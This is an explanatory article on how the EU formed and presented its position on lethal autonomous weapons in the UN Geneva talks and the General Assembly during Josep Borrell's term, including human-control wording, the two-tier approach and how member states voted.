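# The EU's position on lethal autonomous weapons under Josep Borrell, 2019–2024

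## How the EU forms and presents a position on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and the European Union has made statements in those talks on behalf of its member states. Josep Borrell, a Spanish Socialist and former foreign minister of Spain, was the EU's foreign policy chief from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2024. His full title was High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, and the post also made him a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On autonomous weapons, he spoke for a position that the member states' governments had to agree among themselves, and much of it was in place before he took office.

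### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a working definition that several states share. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

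This definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit) and the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that only advises a human decision-maker. Armed forces now use most autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. An operator can nearly always intervene, except with mines.

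States did not agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) during Borrell's five years in office. The definition mattered because a state that secured a narrow one would keep its existing arsenal outside any future rule. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe the 2019 debate in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Most delegations could accept that the talks should address autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and that autonomy is a spectrum with no clear dividing line. India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Russia had argued in 2018 that the talks should deal with future systems and leave aside highly automated weapons already in service. At a late-night session in August 2019, its delegates insisted that autonomy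 was not a key characteristic of LAWS.

According to *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (Santopinto, 2024), neither the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, nor the Commission had adopted a definition of LAWS by April 2024, though the European Parliament had its own. In the statement of 12 April 2018, published as the EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), EU diplomats said that they did not regard "automated, remotely operated, and teleoperated systems" as LAWS. This clearly excludes remotely piloted drones, but "automated" is harder to interpret because the diplomats did not explain where automation ends and autonomy begins. The ICRC considers a ship's close-in gun in its automatic mode an autonomous weapon, but the EU might well consider it an automated one.

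### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Protocol IV, for example, bans blinding lasers, and many governments want another protocol on LAWS. The parties to the CCW first took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and it first met in November 2017. All the parties may attend, as may other states, international organisations and campaign groups. The group's first mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that the parties kept this wording broad on purpose because they still disagreed about what the problem was.

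The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The GGE also decides by consensus. When its members could not agree on conclusions in 2021, the chair annexed a personal, non-binding summary of the discussion to the report.

A CCW conference in November 2026 shows in more detail how the rule works. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia's delegates reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on the last night, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the phrase had been removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the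 closed-door details rest on that account, but the Associated Press also reported that the conference ended with two more years of work on a possible accord and no commitment to binding rules.

Consensus can also produce a text that governments interpret differently. On 4 September 2026, almost two years after Borrell left office, the GGE adopted a report that included a characterisation of LAWS. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story carried by Geo News, presented the text as defining them. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation called the characterisation descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, and said the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. States therefore have a common description of LAWS but still no legal definition.

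EU members form a large bloc among the 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a single state can block a decision they all support. EU diplomats who wanted a result in Geneva therefore had to look for wording that Russia and the United States could also accept.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The GGE's main product before Borrell's term was a list of 11 guiding principles, lettered (a) to (k). Its members agreed on ten in 2018 and added the eleventh in 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed the whole list in November 2019, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

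Principles (b), (c) and (d) deal with human responsibility. Under (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons systems, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. Principle (c), the late addition, concerns human–machine interaction, the ways people direct, supervise or limit a weapon. This interaction should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law, but its "quality and extent" may vary with the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

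The remaining principles are more general. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS. States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. They should also assess risks and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. They should consider whether the technology could help armies comply with IHL, and should not speak of machines as if they were people. They should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The CCW is an appropriate framework for addressing LAWS.

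Santopinto calls the principles vague and non-binding, which seems fair, since they contain no ban and no minimum level of control. The phrase "human control", which was the EU's central term and which most delegations preferred, does not appear on its own in them. Australia and the United States objected that "control" could mean different and even contradictory things, and the American delegation preferred "human judgement". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the American delegation's insistence.

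### How the EU agrees on what to say

Under the Treaty on European Union, the member states' governments decide foreign and defence policy, as a rule by unanimity. The treaty allows majority votes in a few cases, but not on decisions with military or defence implications. Santopinto writes that lethal autonomous weapons are therefore a matter exclusively for the Council and the member states, and that any initiative at EU level needs the agreement of every member state. The Council also made sure that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not cover military uses. In these years the EU therefore had chiefly a diplomatic position on autonomous weapons, and some influence through its spending on defence research.

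Member states agree on the wording of an EU statement for Geneva, though usually without a formal Council decision. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, prepares a draft. National diplomats review it in Brussels and Geneva, and a government that objects to a phrase can keep it out. A member of the EU delegation then reads out the result, normally "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States". The wording reflects this need for agreement. In April 2018 the EU asked for more discussion of "human oversight, human judgement or human control", which includes the preferred term of nearly every side in the debate. In November of that year, in the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2018), it called for progress "without closing off any particular future option", a phrase that probably no one inside or outside the EU would have objected to.

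Countries outside the EU may align themselves with a statement, endorsing the text without having had a say in drafting it. Those that do are mostly neighbours and candidates for membership, and the list changes. Turkey aligned itself in April and August 2018 but is not listed in November 2018 or in either 2019 statement. Norway and Georgia joined in March 2019, and Ukraine and Moldova in August.

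Member states also speak for themselves. The treaty obliges them to uphold EU positions in international organisations, but they may go further or add proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the EU and at least ten of its member states, including Germany, France, Austria and Poland, as speakers on 20 August 2019. The national statements included several variations on the common EU position.

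At the UN the EU can speak but not vote. It is neither a state nor a party to the CCW, and it attends the GGE as an international organisation. In the General Assembly in New York, a 2011 resolution allows EU representatives to speak early in debates and present proposals agreed by the member states, but not to co-sponsor resolutions. The lack of a vote matters less in Geneva, where nobody votes, although the EU itself cannot withhold consensus as its member states can.

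Under the treaty, the High Representative chairs the meetings of foreign ministers, makes proposals, leads the EEAS and expresses the EU's position abroad, but carries out policy as the Council has mandated. Borrell could therefore press for a tougher line on LAWS but could not adopt one himself. A High Representative may also speak in a personal capacity, and such remarks can attract attention, but they do not become the EU's position.

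### The line Borrell inherited

Borrell's predecessor was Federica Mogherini, an Italian politician who held the post from November 2014 to the end of November 2019. Mogherini set out the EU's position to the European Parliament in September 2018, and the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* reduces it to four points:

1. International law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to all weapons systems.
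2. Humans must make the decisions on the use of lethal force, exert control over the weapons they use, and remain accountable for decisions over life and death.
3. The CCW is the appropriate forum for discussing and regulating these weapons.
4. Policy measures should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI, because the same technologies have civilian and military uses.

None of the four points was new in Geneva, since all of them were in the EEAS text of April 2018, five months earlier. This is to be expected when a High Representative voices an agreed line. The wording had become slightly stricter by September. In April, it was that humans "should" make the decisions and exert "sufficient" control; in September, it was that they "must" make the decisions, and "sufficient" had been dropped.

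The four points also resemble the guiding principles. Three of them, on international law, the forum and civilian research, have near equivalents in principles (a), (k) and (j). The EU asked for clearly more than the GGE would grant only on the second point, where it wanted humans to make the decisions and keep control, while the principles require that humans remain responsible. This difference matters because a government can accept responsibility for a weapon that it barely controls.

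Mogherini had discretion over what to emphasise and whom to bring together. She convened a Global Tech Panel of technology executives and experts, which discussed LAWS in New York on 23 September 2019. The EEAS called the subject "a top priority file" in its account of the meeting, *EU pushes for global cooperation on lethal autonomous weapons*. She also linked LAWS to defence investment in *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini at the Annual Conference* (2018), telling the European Defence Agency that humans must always remain in control of lethal force, and then that Europe must invest in AI, robotics and automated systems.

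In March 2019 EU diplomats tried to define human control. Their statement, the EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), has three elements. First, commanders and operators should understand how a system works and how it is likely to interact with its surroundings. Second, commanders should at least keep ultimate responsibility for deploying the system, approve the rules for its use and validate the mission's objectives. The third element repeats Mogherini's second point, that humans must decide on lethal force, control the weapons and answer for the result. The diplomats wanted human control in every phase from research and design to use and transfer, and called it unacceptable to select and engage human targets without some form or level of it.

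How much this demands is debatable. The diplomats noted that in ordinary military practice several people share control over an attack, including the commander, the analyst and the pilot. A commander who understands a weapon, deploys it under approved rules and leaves it to find its own targets would seem to satisfy the first two elements. Whether that commander has also made "the decision" to use lethal force, as the third requires, depends on whether deployment counts as such a decision. The statement does not resolve this, and its drafters asked the GGE what human control means in practice and how states can ensure it.

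In August 2019 the EU was still asking for a common understanding of the "extent and type" of control. The EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), the statement of 20 August, is largely about procedure. The EU welcomed the ten principles then agreed and asked for more, particularly on human–machine interaction, which is the subject of the eleventh. It favoured a preliminary working definition, exchanges on legal reviews of weapons, and voluntary guidance documents. It backed three five-day sessions a year in 2020 and 2021, and warned that the CCW's credibility depended on "concrete and substantive results". The EU did not call for a treaty or a ban in either of these 2019 statements. The two-tier approach, prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest, came later. In November the CCW parties extended the GGE's work for two years, and on 1 December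 Borrell took over.

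## What the EU said in Geneva about human control and prohibition

### From "sufficient" to "appropriate" control

The GGE first met in Borrell's term in September 2020, during the pandemic, and EU diplomats made much the same request as a year earlier. In the EEAS text dated 28 September, they asked states to agree on how people should interact with these weapons and on what would count as "sufficient human control and judgment". Pairing "control" with "judgment" probably made the phrase easier to accept for the American delegation, which preferred "judgment". The diplomats wanted to build on existing IHL "without prejudice to future developments or additions to these rules", and neither asked for new law nor ruled it out.

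In April 2021 the GGE's new chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen, invited written proposals, and on 16 June the European Union (2021) replied with a more specific letter. It proposed that armed forces should deploy a lethal autonomous weapon only when they can exert "an appropriate/sufficient level of human control". The governments had apparently not agreed on which adjective to use. This control could take various forms and be exercised at various stages of the weapon's life cycle. The EU also partly clarified what counts as "the decision" to use lethal force, which it had left open in March 2019. It said that people should decide whether to deploy the weapon, as part of the targeting process, and that those who plan an attack should evaluate its context, but it did not ask for a person to approve each strike.

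Parts of the letter were permissive. The EU wanted the GGE to discuss the technology's possible benefits and avoid hampering military as well as civilian research, whereas Mogherini's point in 2018 had been about civilian research. Much of the further work the EU suggested was voluntary exchange of national practice. In December 2021 the CCW parties renewed the group's mandate and told it to elaborate "possible measures", taking into account the example of the convention's existing protocols (GGE on LAWS, 2022).

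The next session opened in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Procedural disputes took up two days, and delegates met only informally. *EU lines to take* (2022) drops the word "sufficient" and states that human beings "must make the decisions" on lethal force, exert control over the weapons they use and remain accountable. This repeats Mogherini's 2018 formula almost word for word, though it sounds stricter than "sufficient" control. The stated purpose of these requirements was "to ensure compliance with International Law". If control is only a means to lawful conduct, a government that trusts its software to comply with the law can argue that it needs less control. In July 2022 and March 2023, the EU added ethical considerations to the same sentence, which gives critics an answer to that argument.

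At the second session of 2022, in July, the EU backed the two-tier approach. Its *EU Lines to Take* for that session distinguish weapons that armed forces cannot use in accordance with IHL from weapons with autonomous features that they can. In March 2023, EU diplomats added in the *EU Lines to Take* (2023) that states should retain human control "during the whole life-cycle of the weapons system", though the EU had already asked for control in every phase in 2019. More notably, the diplomats proposed a set of good practices "while not excluding the possibility of a legally-binding instrument". A government could accept this wording without supporting a treaty, but none of the EU's earlier texts quoted here mentions one.

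If human control is spread over a weapon's whole life cycle, a government may count careful programming and testing as control and exercise less of it at the moment of attack. The EU's text of March 2023 guards against this to some extent. Under it, people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must ensure that the weapon, and the way they use it, preserve their ability to make the legal judgements that IHL requires. This is probably the EU's most demanding statement on control in these years.

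In mid-November 2024, two weeks before Borrell left office, the EU used softer language. The European Union's *CCW Conference 2024* (2024) calls for "appropriate levels of human control" and for people to remain accountable, but does not say that humans must make the decisions. The diplomats may have been saving space, since the statement also covered mines, incendiary weapons and two wars, and they used the full wording again three months later in Vienna. However, a government could consider a very low level of control "appropriate".

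### How the two-tier approach sorts weapons

A government applying the approach must first decide whether a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. According to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, several states would exclude certain air and missile defence systems on the grounds that these are defensive and run on deterministic algorithms.

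The government then asks whether its forces can use the weapon in accordance with international law, particularly IHL. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

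If the answer is no, the weapon belongs in the first tier. The EU drew this distinction in its texts of July 2022 and March 2023 but did not spell out what should happen to first-tier weapons. On 3 August 2023, in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, its *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* (2023) called on states to "commit not to develop, produce or use" them. The EU did not say whether this should be a legal or a political commitment.

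The second tier covers weapons that armies can use lawfully, and states regulate these. The EU also changed its wording for this tier. It referred only to lawful use in July 2022, but from March 2023 it described the weapons as "requiring regulation to ensure compliance with IHL". The EU asked for this regulation to include human control, human responsibility and measures to reduce risk. Its 2021 letter gives examples of such measures, including rigorous testing, legal reviews, training and restrictions on use.

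The size of the first tier depends on how the word "cannot" is read. An army can use almost any weapon lawfully somewhere, for instance against warships on an empty sea, so the tier is nearly empty if one lawful use is enough to keep a weapon out of it. The tier is larger if a weapon has to be lawful in the conditions its makers intend it for, but the state that wants the weapon would decide what those conditions are. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the EU cites, obliges the protocol's parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Each party makes this determination itself and no international body checks it, so two careful governments could put the same drone in different tiers.

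Critics can also object that the first tier repeats existing law, since no army may use a weapon in breach of IHL, but the ban would extend to development and production. A legal test will not go out of date as technology changes, and it does not ban defensive systems that armies use lawfully. Governments would give up only what they already say they would never do, which makes consensus easier but means the approach may change little.

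The EU took its two-tier approach from proposals by its members and others, and said so in July 2022. France and Germany had submitted a joint proposal in autumn 2021, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). In July 2022 they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a working paper that proposed outlawing fully autonomous lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. This ban was based on human control rather than legality, the basis of the EU's first tier. Few armies would want a weapon outside their chain of command, so the ban would have required them to give up little.

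France and Germany submitted another two-tier paper in 2023, with Bulgaria, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. That year Poland co-sponsored draft articles with the United States, Britain and four other countries. The articles also combined prohibitions with regulation, but based both on existing international humanitarian law. A government could therefore be described as supporting a two-tier approach even if it saw no need for new law.

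### Two stricter tests

The ICRC proposed a legally binding instrument with its own combination of bans and limits in May 2021. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For the remaining weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armies could use them. It would also require effective human supervision and the ability to switch the weapons off in time.

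These bans depend less on each government's reading of the law. A weapon's target profile usually shows whether it targets people. Predictability is harder to judge, because every autonomous weapon leaves its user somewhat uncertain about what it will strike, and "sufficiently" has no agreed threshold. Even so, the ICRC's proposal is much stricter than the EU's 2021 letter, in which predictability and reliability only "require specific considerations in national and military policies". The point remained contentious in Geneva. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected to the removal of a clause from the GGE's draft text that called for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". It considered these qualities essential to meaningful human control.

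The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people goes further than any of the EU's statements. In March 2019 the EU objected only to targeting people without any human control, which implies that it may be acceptable with control. The ICRC's reasons are partly ethical, since it does not think a machine process should decide a person's death, and partly practical. Whether soldiers may shoot someone depends on what that person is doing, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

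The State of Palestine, a party to the CCW, has argued in the talks that a "nominal human input" is not control. The United Nations summary attributes the same view to several states and defines such inputs as those that do "not materially affect the autonomous functions" of selecting or engaging a target. Adopting this view would prevent an army from taking a weapon out of the rules by giving its operator a button to press and declaring that a human had intervened.

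There is some evidence that nominal control is a real danger. *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation, cites research on automation bias showing that people defer more to a machine's suggestions as the machine becomes more autonomous. Operators need to understand the context and have the mental and physical capacity to question what the machine proposes. It is difficult to decide what "materially" means, because whether a button is a real safeguard or a formality may depend on how tired the operator is and how many screens they are watching.

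### An invented example: the ten-second drone

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to circle an area of 20 square kilometres for two hours. The drone compares what its sensors detect with a target profile. When it finds a match, it sends an image to an operator and strikes after ten seconds unless the operator stops it. This example and the two cases that follow are invented.

In the first case, the profile describes a type of tank, and the army has good reason to believe no civilians are in the area. The drone would almost certainly fall in the EU's second tier. A commander chose to deploy it, knows how it works, and has limited where and for how long it can strike. If "the decision" means the decision to deploy, a human has made it. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not apply because the profile describes an object, even though there may be a crew inside. A tank is also military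 by nature, which fits the limits the ICRC wants. The ICRC would still ask whether the commander can predict the drone's effects well enough, for example whether it might strike a tank whose crew is surrendering. Whether the operator's input is nominal would depend on the workload, since an operator has some time to think when one clear image arrives every half hour but not when six arrive at once.

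In the second case the profile describes the heat signature of an adult carrying a long object, who could be a rifleman or a farmer with a hoe. The army's lawyers might reason that their forces can use the drone lawfully on a sealed front line with no civilians for miles, and put it in the second tier. Another government's lawyers might put it in the first, because the drone cannot recognise a surrendering soldier. Both would be applying the EU's test. The EU's March 2023 sentence on preserving legal judgement supports putting the drone in the first tier, since ten seconds of thermal video gives little time to judge whether a stranger is a lawful target. But the EU left that assessment to the people planning the attack.

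The second drone would be unlawful under the ICRC's proposed rules whatever the operator does. The stop button does not make it less autonomous, because the drone still selects and strikes targets unless someone intervenes. The nominal-input argument leads to a similar result, because an operator who lets the ten seconds run out has added nothing to the machine's choice, and one who stops a strike on a guess has hardly exercised judgement. However, the drone does have several elements of control from the Secretary-General's summary, such as limits on targets, area and duration, and a way to interrupt an attack.

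### The 2023 mandate and what followed

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE the more focused task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). "Instrument" could mean a treaty, and "without prejudging its nature" allowed opponents of a treaty to agree. The group had until the 2026 review conference, so when the EU said in November 2024 that it wanted the mandate fulfilled "preferably before the end of 2025", it was asking for results a year early.

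At the first session under this mandate, in March 2024, the GCSP counted EU and NATO states in a growing group supporting the two-tier approach. A more cautious camp doubted the need for new rules, and an informal group of 15 countries from Latin America, Africa and Asia wanted a comprehensive treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text", which he revised from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Adding "identify" could make this definition narrower than the ICRC's.

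In 2025 the EU used both its own wording and wording from the chair's draft. The European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025), delivered in Vienna that February, restored the requirement that humans decide and described the two-tier approach as a path to "possible prohibition and regulation". By October, in an EEAS text for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the EU had adopted the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegations had spent part of the September session debating what this phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The deadline had also slipped. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, the EU said it expected concrete results by the end of 2026.

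Some members went further than the EU did collectively. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), on behalf of 39 parties and three observer states, called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The 39 parties included 14 of the EU's 27 members: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. Poland and the three Baltic states did not join, nor did the Netherlands, probably because it held the chair. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the text. Seventy were CCW parties, which is a majority of the parties but not enough under the consensus rule.

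The EU's right to speak came into dispute shortly before the review conference. The EU had attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and since 2022 had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to cut that slot short if any party complained that they were being political. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda.

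The dispute continued into the conference, where Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise of 21 November 2026 provided for two more years of work to "elaborate" an instrument but left its legal force undecided. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, says that states should work out which weapons IHL allows them to forbid and which they can regulate instead, a division close to the two-tier approach.

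## The 2023 General Assembly resolution and the differences among member states

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has a vote and none has a veto. Austria began to make use of this in 2022. On 21 October it delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The 70 included France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and the three Baltic states, as well as Australia and Japan. The statement presented a combination of prohibitions and regulations as a way forward. According to *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, so many governments could agree because the drafters emphasised common ground and left aside contentious questions, such as whether the outcome had to be legally binding. A year later Austria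 put a resolution to the vote.

### What the Assembly decided

On 22 December 2023, the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. In the preamble, it affirmed that international law applies to these weapons, in particular the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law. It expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, but recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

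In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE. In the second and third, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report within a year. In the fourth, it put the subject on the agenda of its next session.

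The resolution's immediate result was only a report and another debate, but these let the roughly one-third of UN members that do not belong to the CCW express their views. They also allowed Austria to come back with a stronger text. The Assembly did not define autonomous weapons, ban any of them or open treaty negotiations. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the governments that had voted for the resolution to promote such negotiations.

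### How the 27 member states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. All 27 EU member states voted in favour both times. The total was lower in December mostly because 26 countries did not vote.

The committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs, and the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records how each country voted. Twenty-six EU member states supported all 11. Poland abstained on three paragraphs of the preamble. One concerned the challenges that military AI and autonomy raise, another concerned the risk of an arms race, and the third recognised the Secretary-General's work on the subject in his New Agenda for Peace, which called for a treaty by 2026. The United States,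 whose objections to "human control" had shaped the Geneva texts, voted for all three.

The Polish delegate did not explain the three abstentions, but she wanted the GGE to identify opportunities as well as challenges, and said that other forums often neglected the balance between humanitarian aspects and military necessity. Judging by these remarks, Poland probably found the two paragraphs on risks one-sided and the third too close to endorsing a treaty.

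Co-sponsorship divided the member states more evenly. The United Nations list of sponsors has 43 countries, 15 of them in the EU.

| Member states | Co-sponsored Austria's draft | Separate votes on 11 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands | Yes, from the start | For all 11 |
| Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Slovenia | Yes, joined later | For all 11 |
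| Estonia, Finland, France, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden | No | For all 11 |
| Poland | No | For 8, abstained on 3 |

Co-sponsorship of the draft resolution is only a rough guide to which states wanted new law. Hungary co-sponsored the draft but did not join Brazil's September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. Finland, France, Portugal, Spain and Sweden joined the statement but had not co-sponsored the draft.

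Another vote on the same day may explain some of the hesitation. The committee took up a resolution on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a ban that a group of states had negotiated outside the UN. Seven EU members abstained: Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Poland and Romania. Of these, only Cyprus co-sponsored Austria's draft. Governments that had stayed out of one such ban might reasonably be wary of a process that could lead to another. This does not explain the hesitation of France, Spain or Sweden, which voted for the cluster munitions resolution.

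### The dispute over the forum

The EU had spoken in the First Committee on 23 October, 12 days after Austria submitted its draft. Its representative delivered an abridged statement on behalf of the member states and nine other countries, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). He backed the two-tier approach and repeated the EU's call for human control and accountability. He also said, "The CCW is the relevant forum, and we expect it to deliver results."

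The EU representative did not mention Austria's draft in the delivered version of the speech, although he welcomed an Irish-led declaration on explosive weapons and a new UN framework on ammunition. Speakers for groups had only seven minutes, which may be why he left it out. Another possible reason is that the member states had not agreed on a common line, since an endorsement would have needed the consent of governments that chose not to co-sponsor. Their votes nine days later show that none of them objected to the text as a whole.

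Russia's delegation told the committee that the draft aimed to undermine the GGE, which it called "the only and best forum" for the subject. It argued that the states doing the main research already took part in the GGE, and that the group balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Russia also opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium, so it did not want the GGE to produce the outcome that Austria wanted.

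The United States voted for the resolution because it thought the Secretary-General's report could help the GGE. It called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" for its mix of diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise, and said it would not support a parallel process. Australia took nearly the same position. South Korea also voted in favour but warned against an "arbitrary deadline". China abstained, partly because it thought a new discussion in the Assembly would harm the existing one, and partly because the resolution often used "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal". But it supported a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right".

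Other governments thought the Geneva talks were too slow or too narrow. Egypt blamed the lack of results on states that believed they could keep an absolute lead in the technology and so resisted new rules. Indonesia valued the chance to include countries outside the CCW. Pakistan wanted the GGE to negotiate a protocol and saw the Assembly's role as complementary. South Africa supported the resolution but abstained on the paragraph requesting the report, arguing that CCW parties had already made their views known and that the report would be expensive.

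The fear of a parallel process had a precedent. Brazil's delegate recalled in the same meeting that his country had taken part in CCW talks on cluster munitions but stayed out of the separate negotiations outside the convention, because it thought they weakened it. Supporters of a treaty can draw the opposite lesson, since those negotiations produced a ban. However, neither Russia nor the United States joined the ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind two of the most important military powers.

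In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW parties negotiate a legally binding instrument. Austria's 2023 draft resolution was much more cautious. Turkey abstained but acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the text to emphasise the CCW's role, and Poland found the link to the GGE "satisfactory". These concessions probably helped Austria win the votes of governments that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

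The EU's wording lay between Austria's aims and the American position. The EU called the CCW "the relevant forum", which suggests it was the only one, but did not warn against a parallel process or describe the Assembly's involvement as harmful. It also said it expected results, without saying what its members would do if there were none. Austria could treat that as a reason to act in New York, and Poland as a reason to stay in Geneva.

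### The EU's reply to the Secretary-General

The EU sent its views to the Secretary-General on 25 May 2024, and the United Nations published them in his report that summer, alongside governments' replies. Most of the text repeats language from Geneva, including the full formula on human control. Its most concrete demand, in the passage on the two-tier approach, is that states "should commit not to develop, produce or use" weapons that cannot comply with international law, and should regulate systems with autonomous features.

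As in the Conference on Disarmament in August 2023, the EU did not say whether this commitment should be legally binding. In its reply, the EU called for "principles, international norms and regulations" but did not mention the possibility of a treaty, which EU diplomats had left open in March 2023. It also described the CCW as "an appropriate framework", which is the wording of the GGE's guiding principles and weaker than "the relevant forum".

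Member states that accepted this text disagreed about what should follow from it. Austria and Ireland favoured a treaty. Austria's submission described a conference it had held in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, with more than 1,000 participants and delegates from 144 states, more than belong to the CCW. Austria was also making a point about the forum by holding the event outside Geneva, where the CCW meets.

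France and Germany supported the EU's two-tier approach, but their joint paper of 2022 based the ban on whether a weapon is under human control rather than on whether it can be used lawfully. A weapon under a proper chain of command may still be too indiscriminate to use lawfully. The two governments differed over tactics in 2023, when Germany was among the first sponsors of Austria's draft resolution and France did not sponsor it.

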